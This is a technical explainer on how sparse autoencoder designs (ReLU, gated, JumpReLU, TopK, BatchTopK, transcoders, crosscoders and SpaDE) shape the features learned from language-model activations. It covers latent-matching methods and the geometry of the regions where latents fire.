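# How sparse autoencoder architecture changes the learned feature decomposition

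## The architectures and how their latents are compared

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each part corresponds to something the larger model represents, such as "this text is in French". Trenton Bricken and colleagues and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2023 and got parts that people could interpret. Several redesigns followed, most of them meant to reconstruct the activity more accurately from the same number of parts. Sparse autoencoders of different designs can break down the activity of the same layer of the same model into different parts, so anyone who treats the parts as evidence about the model needs to know how much they depend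 on the autoencoder's design.

### Activations and features in superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, this vector has 768 numbers. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream or on the output of either block.

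The single numbers in an activation seldom have a clean meaning, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents. In the simplest picture each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the activation is a weighted sum

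$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of the feature on the current token. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. If the model stores ten thousand features there, their directions overlap, and a readout along one direction picks up some of the others. The scheme can still work when only a few features are present on any one token, since the interference is then rare and a nonlinear readout can suppress most of it. This remains a hypothesis about any given trained model. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron with many meanings proves little by itself: the same symptom appears when perfectly orthogonal feature directions fail to line up with the neuron axes.

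### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to run that sum backwards with both the directions and the strengths unknown. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent, the pre-activation $\pi$. An activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever remains:

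$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A latent is one learned unit of this network. Its encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, governs when it fires. Its decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is added to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Widths are large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. The word "latent" is deliberately neutral, because calling the units features would assume that they match something in the model.

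Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on firing too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity over reconstruction. The auxiliary term serves other purposes, such as reviving dead latents, which have stopped firing altogether. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Good reconstruction at low L0 does not guarantee useful latents. Gao and colleagues describe the degenerate case of an infinitely wide dictionary that fires one latent per token. It could place a latent at every point in activation space and reconstruct perfectly while exposing no structure.

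### ReLU, the L1 penalty and shrinkage

The original design uses the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, with the L1 penalty $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 sum changes smoothly, but halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, training normally keeps each decoder column at length one.

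The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of latent activations, because it penalizes how strongly a latent fires when the aim was only to penalize whether it fires. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one latent, whose activation $f$ should be 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss $(1-f)^2 + f$ is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the autoencoder reconstructs half of what it should. With the decoder fixed, a lone latent whose correct value is $a$ settles at $a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

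This shrinkage appears in trained dictionaries. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed the single factor that would best rescale all the reconstructions, and found that those of ReLU autoencoders were too small, increasingly so as $\lambda$ grew. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of which latents fire on each token, then re-optimised only the firing strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones, which have no L1 penalty.

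An experiment in the gated paper suggests that the L1 penalty worsens the latents' directions as well as shrinking their activations. The researchers took ReLU autoencoders trained on a one-layer model, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and gated autoencoders, so most of the gap must come from the directions.

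### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

The gated autoencoder splits the encoder into one path that switches latents on and another that sets their strength:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}(x))$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 where its condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, so it does not directly penalize the magnitudes. Since the on-off step passes no gradient back to the gate, training adds an auxiliary loss that trains the positive gate values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy prevents this loss from changing the real decoder directions.

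To save parameters the two paths share their encoder directions. The magnitude row for latent $i$ is the gate row multiplied by a learned factor $e^{r_i}$, and each path has its own bias. A little algebra then shows that the gate opens exactly when the magnitude pre-activation exceeds

$$\theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\, b_{\text{gate},i}$$

A gated encoder with shared directions is thus an ordinary encoder with one threshold per latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, made that threshold an explicit learned parameter:

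$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A latent's pre-activation is often slightly above zero on tokens where its feature is absent, and ReLU passes these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also reduces every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes them and leaves everything above it unchanged.

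JumpReLU autoencoders penalise L0 itself, $S(f) = \|f\|_0$. This brings back the problem that L1 was there to avoid. Nudging a threshold changes nothing on a given token until the pre-activation crosses it, so the loss on that token has no useful slope. The average loss over many tokens does have one, and the *Jumping Ahead* team derived it:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

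with $d_i$ the decoder direction of the latent and $p_i$ the probability density of its pre-activation. $I_i$ measures how much reconstruction suffers when a borderline firing is lost. If borderline firings are worth less than $\lambda$ on average, the threshold goes up, and if they are worth more it comes down. In practice training estimates this slope with straight-through gradients. The forward pass uses the true jump; the backward pass pretends that the jump is a steep ramp of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold, so only tokens that land inside that narrow window move it. The encoder and decoder weights receive no gradient from the L0 penalty and train on reconstruction alone.

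### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ by construction. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that trains dead latents to fit the remaining error. Gao and colleagues conceded that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably not ideal, because some tokens carry more information than others.

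*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes an encoder that selects the largest activations across a whole batch instead of separately for each token. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. In the trained autoencoders, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The beginning-of-sequence token, which carries little information, activated very few.

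Under this rule, which latents fire on a token depends on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the competition with a fixed threshold shared by all latents. They find the smallest activation that survived in each of a number of batches and set the threshold to the average of these minima. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) instead sets the threshold so that the expected number of active latents is $k$. With either method, a BatchTopK dictionary in use is a JumpReLU dictionary with one shared threshold. Switching to a threshold seems to have little effect on reconstruction. In the 2025 paper's tests, the largest change was for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, whose explained variance fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511.

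### The rules on two tokens

Suppose a dictionary has five latents. On token A their pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and -0.5, and on token B they are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and -1.0.

| Rule | What fires on A | What fires on B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 3.0, 1.2 | nothing |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.8 |

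A gated encoder with shared directions behaves like the JumpReLU row, with its thresholds coming out of the biases.

TopK keeps the third latent off on A, where it scores 0.9, but lets the second latent fire on B, where it scores 0.7. No threshold shared by the latents could produce that pattern, because under TopK whether a latent fires depends on how the other latents score on the same token. Under BatchTopK, it also depends on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the ten numbers, and three of those belong to A, so the second latent doesn't fire on B. If B were batched with a second copy of itself instead, BatchTopK would keep 0.8 and 0.7 from each copy, and the second latent would fire. Under JumpReLU, whether a latent fires doesn't depend on other latents or tokens, but a token can be left with no active latents. If that happens to B, its reconstruction is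 just the decoder bias.

The example gives all the rules the same pre-activations, so it understates the differences between them. During training, the rule determines which latents receive a gradient on each token, and this also shapes the encoder and decoder directions and the region of activation space where each latent fires.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Besides the activation function, dictionaries differ in what they take as input and what they are trained to reconstruct. Any of the activation functions above can be used with any of these choices.

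A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

where $z(x)$ holds the latent activations and $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. Apart from the target this is the ReLU autoencoder again. But the target changes what a latent is. An autoencoder's latent describes a pattern in one vector. A transcoder's latent describes a piece of a computation: its encoder direction lies in the space of MLP inputs, its decoder direction in the space of MLP outputs, and between them they state that when this pattern comes in, that vector goes out. The practical attraction is in tracing circuits. The direct effect of an earlier transcoder latent on a later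 one is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction, and that number holds for every input.

A crosscoder reconstructs several layers at once, or several models. In the basic form that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, each latent sums evidence from all the layers and has a separate decoder direction for each:

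$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\,l}(x) = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

with $a^l(x)$ the activation at layer $l$. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions, so a latent pays for every layer it writes to. A weakly causal version reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. There is also a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs from there on. With two models in place of two layers, a latent whose decoder direction is long for one model and close to zero for the other is a candidate for something that only the first model represents.

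In a crosscoder, directions in different layers count as the same latent if they share one activation per input. The latent's direction may therefore change from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that most directions changed substantially, even across layers where the latent stayed strong.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

An autoencoder's latents have no inherent order. Shuffling them, while keeping each encoder row with its decoder column, reorders the weight matrices but doesn't change the function the autoencoder computes. So before comparing two dictionaries, we have to decide which of their latents correspond.

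The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. For example, among 16,000 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the closest to any given one typically has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.15. *PhysSAE* (2026) computes such a chance level from random dictionaries of the same size and reports it alongside its results.

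Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second. The average of these best similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity,

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries. One-to-one matching lets each latent be used only once. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

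Nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm can give different results for the same two dictionaries. Suppose dictionary P has one latent for French news and one for French fiction. Dictionary Q has a single latent for French, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two in P, and an unrelated latent with cosines of 0.2 and 0.3. From P to Q, nearest-neighbour matching finds a good match for both of P's latents, and the mean maximum cosine is 0.85. From Q to P, it finds a good match only for the French latent, and the mean falls to 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the French latent with French news and the unrelated latent with French fiction, so it finds one good match out of two in either direction.

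By convention, most work requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a "good" match between latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, provide some support for this threshold. They trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed and found that the similarities of matched latents fell into two groups, one high and one low. They count a latent as shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions independently give it the same partner, and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Later studies often use decoder directions alone, which is more lenient. Because the threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, it helps when a study reports results at several thresholds, as *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) does from 0.5 to 0.9.

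In practice, the choice of matching method has mattered less than the French example suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used nearest neighbours, then repeated the analysis with Hungarian matching and got almost the same set of matched latents (the intersection of the two sets was 0.978 of their union). Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. But these checks compared runs with the same architecture and width. Many-to-one matches should be more common when one architecture splits a feature that another keeps whole, which is the case of interest here. Hungarian matching is one-to-one, so it will count some of the fragments as unmatched.

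A deeper limitation is that cosine similarity compares only the latents' directions and ignores when they fire. The four dictionaries in the table above have identical directions, so any matching method based on cosine similarity would score them as the same, although they fire on different tokens. *PhysSAE* therefore also correlates when and how strongly the matched latents fire. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test on the network's output.

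The result also depends on which latents are compared. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along one direction. TopK autoencoders reconstruct that direction from a few latents that differ in each run, and in the worst-affected models these latents dominate any ranking by importance. A comparison of only the most important latents can therefore show far less agreement between runs than a comparison of the whole dictionary.

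### What to hold fixed

None of these measures explains why two dictionaries differ. Besides architecture, the most obvious possible cause is width, the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) divides a larger dictionary's latents into those that resemble latents in a smaller dictionary and those the smaller one lacks, and it calls the choice of size subjective. Dictionaries of different widths would therefore differ even if the activation function had no effect. Many published comparisons use unequal widths on purpose. In the gated experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baseline 50% more latents because gated training takes up to 50% more compute. This is fair for comparing reconstruction, but it makes the effect of architecture on the latents hard to separate from the effect of width.

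L0 needs the same care and is harder to match. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders set it directly, but ReLU, gated and JumpReLU autoencoders control it only through $\lambda$, so reaching a target L0 takes a sweep of training runs. Bussmann and colleagues criticize the original JumpReLU evaluation for comparing autoencoders with significantly different sparsity. Matching on explained variance instead is risky in models where one direction dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

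Retraining the same design with a different random seed yields a partly different dictionary. Disagreement between TopK and ReLU is therefore evidence of an architectural effect only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between one TopK run and the next, and estimating that takes several seeds per design. Using the same seed for every autoencoder can overstate how well their latents agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match latents across neighbouring layers of the collection.

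Training data also changes the latents, though some of the evidence is confounded. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares two TopK dictionaries of equal width on the small model Pythia-70M. It finds both similarities and differences, and suggests that autoencoders depend heavily on their dataset. One dictionary was trained on 100 million tokens of one corpus with $k = 32$, the other on 8.2 billion tokens of another with $k = 16$. The corpus may well matter, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the amount of training and L0.

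Even when width, L0, seed and data are all equal, the training recipe can differ. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares how much damage results from removing single latents. Across different models, removing TopK latents did more damage than removing JumpReLU latents, but the order reversed among dictionaries of equal width on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Two sets of JumpReLU latents on that layer, from different makers, had median damages of 2.06 and 0.51 on a logarithmic scale. The lengths of the decoder directions are one likely reason for the gap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the current open suite for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its dictionaries are JumpReLU, but their training also penalised latents that fire very often and used a nested loss that makes the early part of the dictionary reconstruct the activation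 by itself. If such a dictionary differs from a plain TopK one, the threshold is only one possible cause.

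## Clusters in a plane: the shape of the region where a latent fires

A latent's firing region is the set of activation vectors on which it is active. In the two-token example, every rule had the same encoder directions, but different latents fired because the activation function determines where a firing region ends. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derived the shapes each activation function allows. They then trained autoencoders on artificial clusters of points, a small grammar model and an image model to see which groups of inputs a single latent could pick out.

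### Activation functions as projections

Hindupur and colleagues treat the activation function as a search for the nearest allowed point. The encoder computes the pre-activations $\pi(x)$, and the activation function returns the closest vector in a constraint set $C$:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_{z \in C} \|z - \pi(x)\|_2^2$$

Mathematicians call this an orthogonal projection onto $C$. For ReLU, $C$ is the set of vectors with no negative entries, and the nearest vector in $C$ keeps the positive pre-activations and replaces the negative ones with zero. For TopK, $C$ is the set of vectors with no negative entries and at most $k$ nonzero ones. Zeroing an entry of size $v$ adds $v^2$ to the squared distance, so the nearest vector keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations. TopK with $k = 2$ therefore kept 3.0 and 1.2 on token A.

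JumpReLU is harder to describe as a projection. Its outputs are either zero or above $\theta$, so the nearest output to a pre-activation of $0.9\,\theta$ is about $\theta$, but JumpReLU returns zero. Hindupur and colleagues therefore write it as a ReLU shifted by $\theta$ plus a step of height $\theta$, and show that the step is also a projection, onto the corners of a cube. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive JumpReLU more directly by adding a penalty to half the squared distance. If the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, keeping a pre-activation $v$ adds $\lambda$ to the total and zeroing it adds $v^2/2$. Keeping $v$ gives the smaller total when $v > \sqrt{2\lambda}$, so the result is JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the activation, as in the L1 penalty, instead gives $\max(v - \lambda, 0)$, which shrinks every active latent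 by $\lambda$.

ReLU and JumpReLU apply the constraint or penalty to each entry separately, while TopK limits the vector as a whole. A latent can therefore be set to zero because others had higher pre-activations only under TopK. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call these two cases absolute and relative activation, respectively, in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*.

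### Half-spaces and cones

A ReLU latent with encoder direction $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ fires where $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$. This is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The direction sets the boundary's tilt and the bias sets its position. A JumpReLU latent fires where $w_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta_i$, which moves the boundary by $\theta_i / \|w_i\|$ and leaves it flat and parallel to the old one. The same goes for a gated encoder with shared directions, whose threshold comes from its two biases. (If the gate and the magnitude path had separate directions, the latent would fire where two half-spaces overlap.)

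A ReLU latent with its bias lowered by $\theta_i$ would have the same firing region but weaker activations. The two designs therefore allow firing regions of the same shapes, and their latents differ because training places the boundaries differently.

TopK regions take more work. Leave out the biases for the moment. A set $M$ of $k$ latents wins the competition on the inputs where every member outranks every non-member:

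$$w_m \cdot x \ge w_q \cdot x \quad \text{for all } m \in M,\; q \notin M$$

Each inequality defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, perpendicular to $w_m - w_q$. With $N$ latents there are $k(N-k)$ inequalities, and their intersection is a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin. Latent $i$ fires in the union of the cones of all the sets $M$ that contain it, minus any part where its own pre-activation is negative. Nearly every wall of that region depends on some other latent's encoder direction, so the region can change even when $w_i$ doesn't.

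The region where a latent fires can also come in several pieces. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single input number $x$, $k = 2$, and three latents whose pre-activations are $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. When $x$ is between $-1$ and $1$, the other two pre-activations are both larger than the first latent's, so the first latent is silent. It fires when $x$ is below $-1$ or above $1$, so its region is not a half-space.

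That example and the TopK formula of Bussmann and colleagues both use a separate bias for each latent. These biases shift the walls so that they need not meet at one point, and the pieces are no longer cones. The pieces are cones in the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, which at most subtracts one shared vector from the input before encoding, and this only moves the tip of the cones.

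BatchTopK is a relative rule during training, but its regions should still be close to half-spaces in practice. Bussmann and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 activations, so $k = 32$ keeps 131,072 latent values per batch, of which one token accounts for 32 on average. A single token therefore cannot move the cutoff far, and each latent fires roughly where its pre-activation exceeds a threshold shared by the whole batch. After training, the threshold is fixed and the regions are exact half-spaces, like those of JumpReLU.

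### Three latents in a plane

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has two latents, with zero biases and encoder directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. For an input of length $r$ at angle $\varphi$, their pre-activations are $r\cos\varphi$ and $r\sin\varphi$. Under ReLU, the first latent fires when its pre-activation is positive, which is between -90 and 90 degrees. Under TopK with $k = 1$, its pre-activation must also exceed the second latent's, so it fires only between -90 and 45 degrees.

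If we add a third latent at -45 degrees and leave the other two unchanged, the first latent outranks the third only on inputs above -22.5 degrees, because those are closer in angle to 0 than to -45.

| Rule | First latent fires, two latents | First latent fires, three latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | -90° to 90° | -90° to 90° |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | -90° to 45° | -22.5° to 45° |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | -90° to 90° | -90° to 90° |

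With $k = 1$, adding the new latent halves the first latent's region, from 135 degrees to 67.5. The first latent's weights don't change, so its cosine similarity with its earlier self is still 1. With $k = 2$, the region stays the same, because no input in the first latent's half-plane is closer to both of the other latents than to the first. Competition between latents has an effect when $k$ is small compared with the number of latents that could respond to the input.

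Further training would then move the directions as well. Suppose the inputs have length one and are spread evenly over all angles. With $k = 1$ and the encoder frozen, the best decoder direction for the first latent is the one that fits the region where it fires. Adding the third latent moves that direction from about -10 degrees to about +10. A new latent affects decoder directions under ReLU too, since latents that fire together jointly reconstruct the input. But a ReLU latent's firing region changes only when its own weights change.

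Whether a latent fires can also depend on the input's length. Without biases, TopK selects the same latents for $(0.1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, because scaling an input scales all the pre-activations by the same factor. A JumpReLU latent with threshold 1 fires on the second point but not the first.

### Clusters that no half-plane can isolate

A latent can pick out one group of inputs and nothing else only if the group fits the shape of a region where the latent can fire. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can do this if and only if the group's convex hull (the shape of a skin stretched tightly around it) does not overlap the convex hull of all the other inputs.

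Hindupur and colleagues deliberately broke this condition in their first experiment. They placed six round clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with centers alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle, and the three inner ones lie inside it. A half-plane can contain one outer cluster alone, but any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. They trained dictionaries of 128 latents at a range of sparsity levels and scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (how much of what it fires on belongs to the cluster) with recall (how much of the cluster it fires on) and equals 1 for a perfect match.

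The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. A half-plane that contains a whole inner cluster and the two outer clusters beside it has a precision of one third and an F1 of exactly 0.5. This fits the finding that the ReLU and JumpReLU codes for three of the clusters were strongly correlated. A half-plane tilted to one side would include only one outer neighbor and score about 0.67. The half-plane shape therefore rules out a perfect score on an inner cluster, but the drop from 0.67 to 0.5 comes from where training put the boundaries.

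TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because wedge-shaped regions should be able to separate six clusters at six different angles. The likely cause is $k$, which ranged from 4 to 64 even though two directions are enough to span the plane. At these values, the competition between latents still lets each one fire over a wide region, as in the $k = 2$ row of the table. Hindupur and colleagues also noticed that at high L0 the TopK autoencoder reconstructed the data with just two latents serving as a pair of axes, so a separate latent for each cluster was unnecessary.

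ReLU latents did fire on the inner clusters, but they also fired on the neighboring clusters. Anyone reading such a latent's top examples would see a mixture, and might conclude that the model itself doesn't distinguish the clusters. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) overstate their own result when they write in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a plain-language account of the work, that a latent "will never activate" for a concept outside the allowed shapes.

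### Clusters of unequal dimension

Firing regions don't determine how many latents a group of inputs gets. The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. They had the same total variance, spread evenly over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. When $k$ latents fire on an input, its reconstruction must lie in the $k$-dimensional subspace that their directions span, so clusters with more dimensions should need more latents per input.

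ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders fired more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and allocated more of their 512 latents to them. TopK fired the same number everywhere and allocated a similar share of the dictionary to each cluster. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, for example at $k = 8$ for the six-dimensional one. The experiment used only powers of two for $k$, and every cluster's dimension is two less than a power of two, so it does not show whether $k = 5$ would have been enough for six dimensions, where $k = 4$ failed and $k = 8$ succeeded. It does show that the required $k$ grows with dimension and that no small $k$ suits all five clusters.

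BatchTopK, which the experiment did not include, avoids this limit by letting the number of active latents vary from token to token. Flexible L0 has a drawback too, since the ReLU and JumpReLU latents fired across several clusters at the denser settings, though not at the sparser ones.

### An encoder built to test the account

If mismatched regions and a fixed $k$ cause these failures, an encoder without either limit should avoid them. Hindupur and colleagues built one, the sparsemax distance encoder or SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and its score depends on the squared distance to the input:

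$$f(x) = \text{Sparsemax}\big(-\beta\, d(x)\big), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax is also a projection, but onto the vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. Such a vector can have one or more nonzero entries, so the number of active latents can vary with the input. The learned scale $\beta$ controls how local the latents are. With two prototypes, both latents fire where the squared distances to the prototypes differ by less than $1/\beta$, and elsewhere only the latent with the nearer prototype fires.

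Although SpaDE scores latents by distance, its pre-activations are effectively linear, as in the other designs. The squared distance expands to $d_i(x) = \|x\|^2 - 2\,w_i \cdot x + \|w_i\|^2$. The first term is the same for every latent, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change sparsemax's output. The remaining terms give a linear pre-activation with a bias proportional to $-\|w_i\|^2$. This bias lowers the scores of latents whose prototypes are far from the origin, so latents with nearer prototypes can score highest on the inner clusters. A TopK encoder with a bias for each latent could in principle learn the same bias.

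On the clusters in the plane, SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 for both inner and outer clusters, though the encoder also split one cluster into two subgroups. On the clusters of unequal dimension, one hyperparameter setting gave each cluster an L0 almost equal to its dimension. These results support the account as a whole, but they don't show which change produced them, because SpaDE changes the scoring, the activation function and the training penalty together. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, introduces a variant that keeps sparsemax but scores prototypes by cosine similarity, so the effect of the distance score can be tested more or less separately from the other changes.

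Two further experiments used real networks. For the first, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar, then trained dictionaries of 256 latents on its middle residual stream. The concepts were parts of speech, which form visible clusters in the activations. TopK again needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%. SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 score. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity level for each part of speech. The comparison somewhat favored the older designs, because the researchers picked the hyperparameters that gave each of them its best F1 but reused for SpaDE the values that had worked on the artificial clusters.

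The other network was DINOv2, an image model from Meta, run on ten classes of photographs. SpaDE had the most class-specific latents for every class and reached a perfect F1 for four of them, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn. Its latents also picked out fins, snouts and church windows. This experiment is less informative about superposition than about clusters, because the dictionaries had only 200 latents for activations of 768 dimensions and so could not represent more features than dimensions. Latents of all four designs also fired across classes to some extent, though SpaDE's did so for fewer pairs of classes.

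### Several latents for one concept

Each of these scores is for a single latent. Zhang and colleagues also considered combining latents by selecting only the inputs where several chosen latents fire together. With ReLU, these inputs lie in an intersection of half-spaces, which can enclose a group from several sides. Zhang and colleagues prove that finitely many ReLU latents can isolate a group exactly when no point from outside the group lies inside or right up against its convex hull. This condition is weaker than the one for a single latent. The inner clusters of the previous experiment, which no single half-plane can isolate, would satisfy it, apart from stray points in their tails.

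The trained dictionaries behaved much as the theorem suggests. On eight separate clusters in a plane, the best single ReLU latent for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. With TopK, one latent reached 0.441 and three together reached 0.958. These are the best results from ten seeds, so they don't show what training usually finds. A single TopK latent did only slightly better than a single ReLU latent, perhaps because about 7 of the 16 TopK latents fired on each input, so the competition among them was mild.

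The difference between the architectures was clearer with real data. Zhang and colleagues used image embeddings for ten classes of photographs and text embeddings of Yelp reviews with one to five stars, for a total of 15 concepts. For 13 of them, reaching the best ReLU score took more than one latent. When the search covered both architectures, a single TopK latent scored best for 12 of the 15. Competing latents already bound the region where a TopK latent fires, so one such region can replace several ReLU half-spaces. The simplicity is partly only apparent, because the region depends on the other latents in the dictionary. The label "tench" may fit a TopK latent well only because of those other latents, and could fit worse with a different set.

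Competition can also stop a latent from firing on inputs that belong to its concept. Zhang and colleagues compare a TopK region with the half-space that has the same pre-activation, and weigh the false positives that competing latents remove against the true positives they remove. They also found lost true positives in TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, where a latent for tokens beginning with "s" failed to fire on some of those tokens. In most of these cases its pre-activation was still positive, but other latents ranked higher. In one dictionary, a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead on 306 of the 682 missed tokens.

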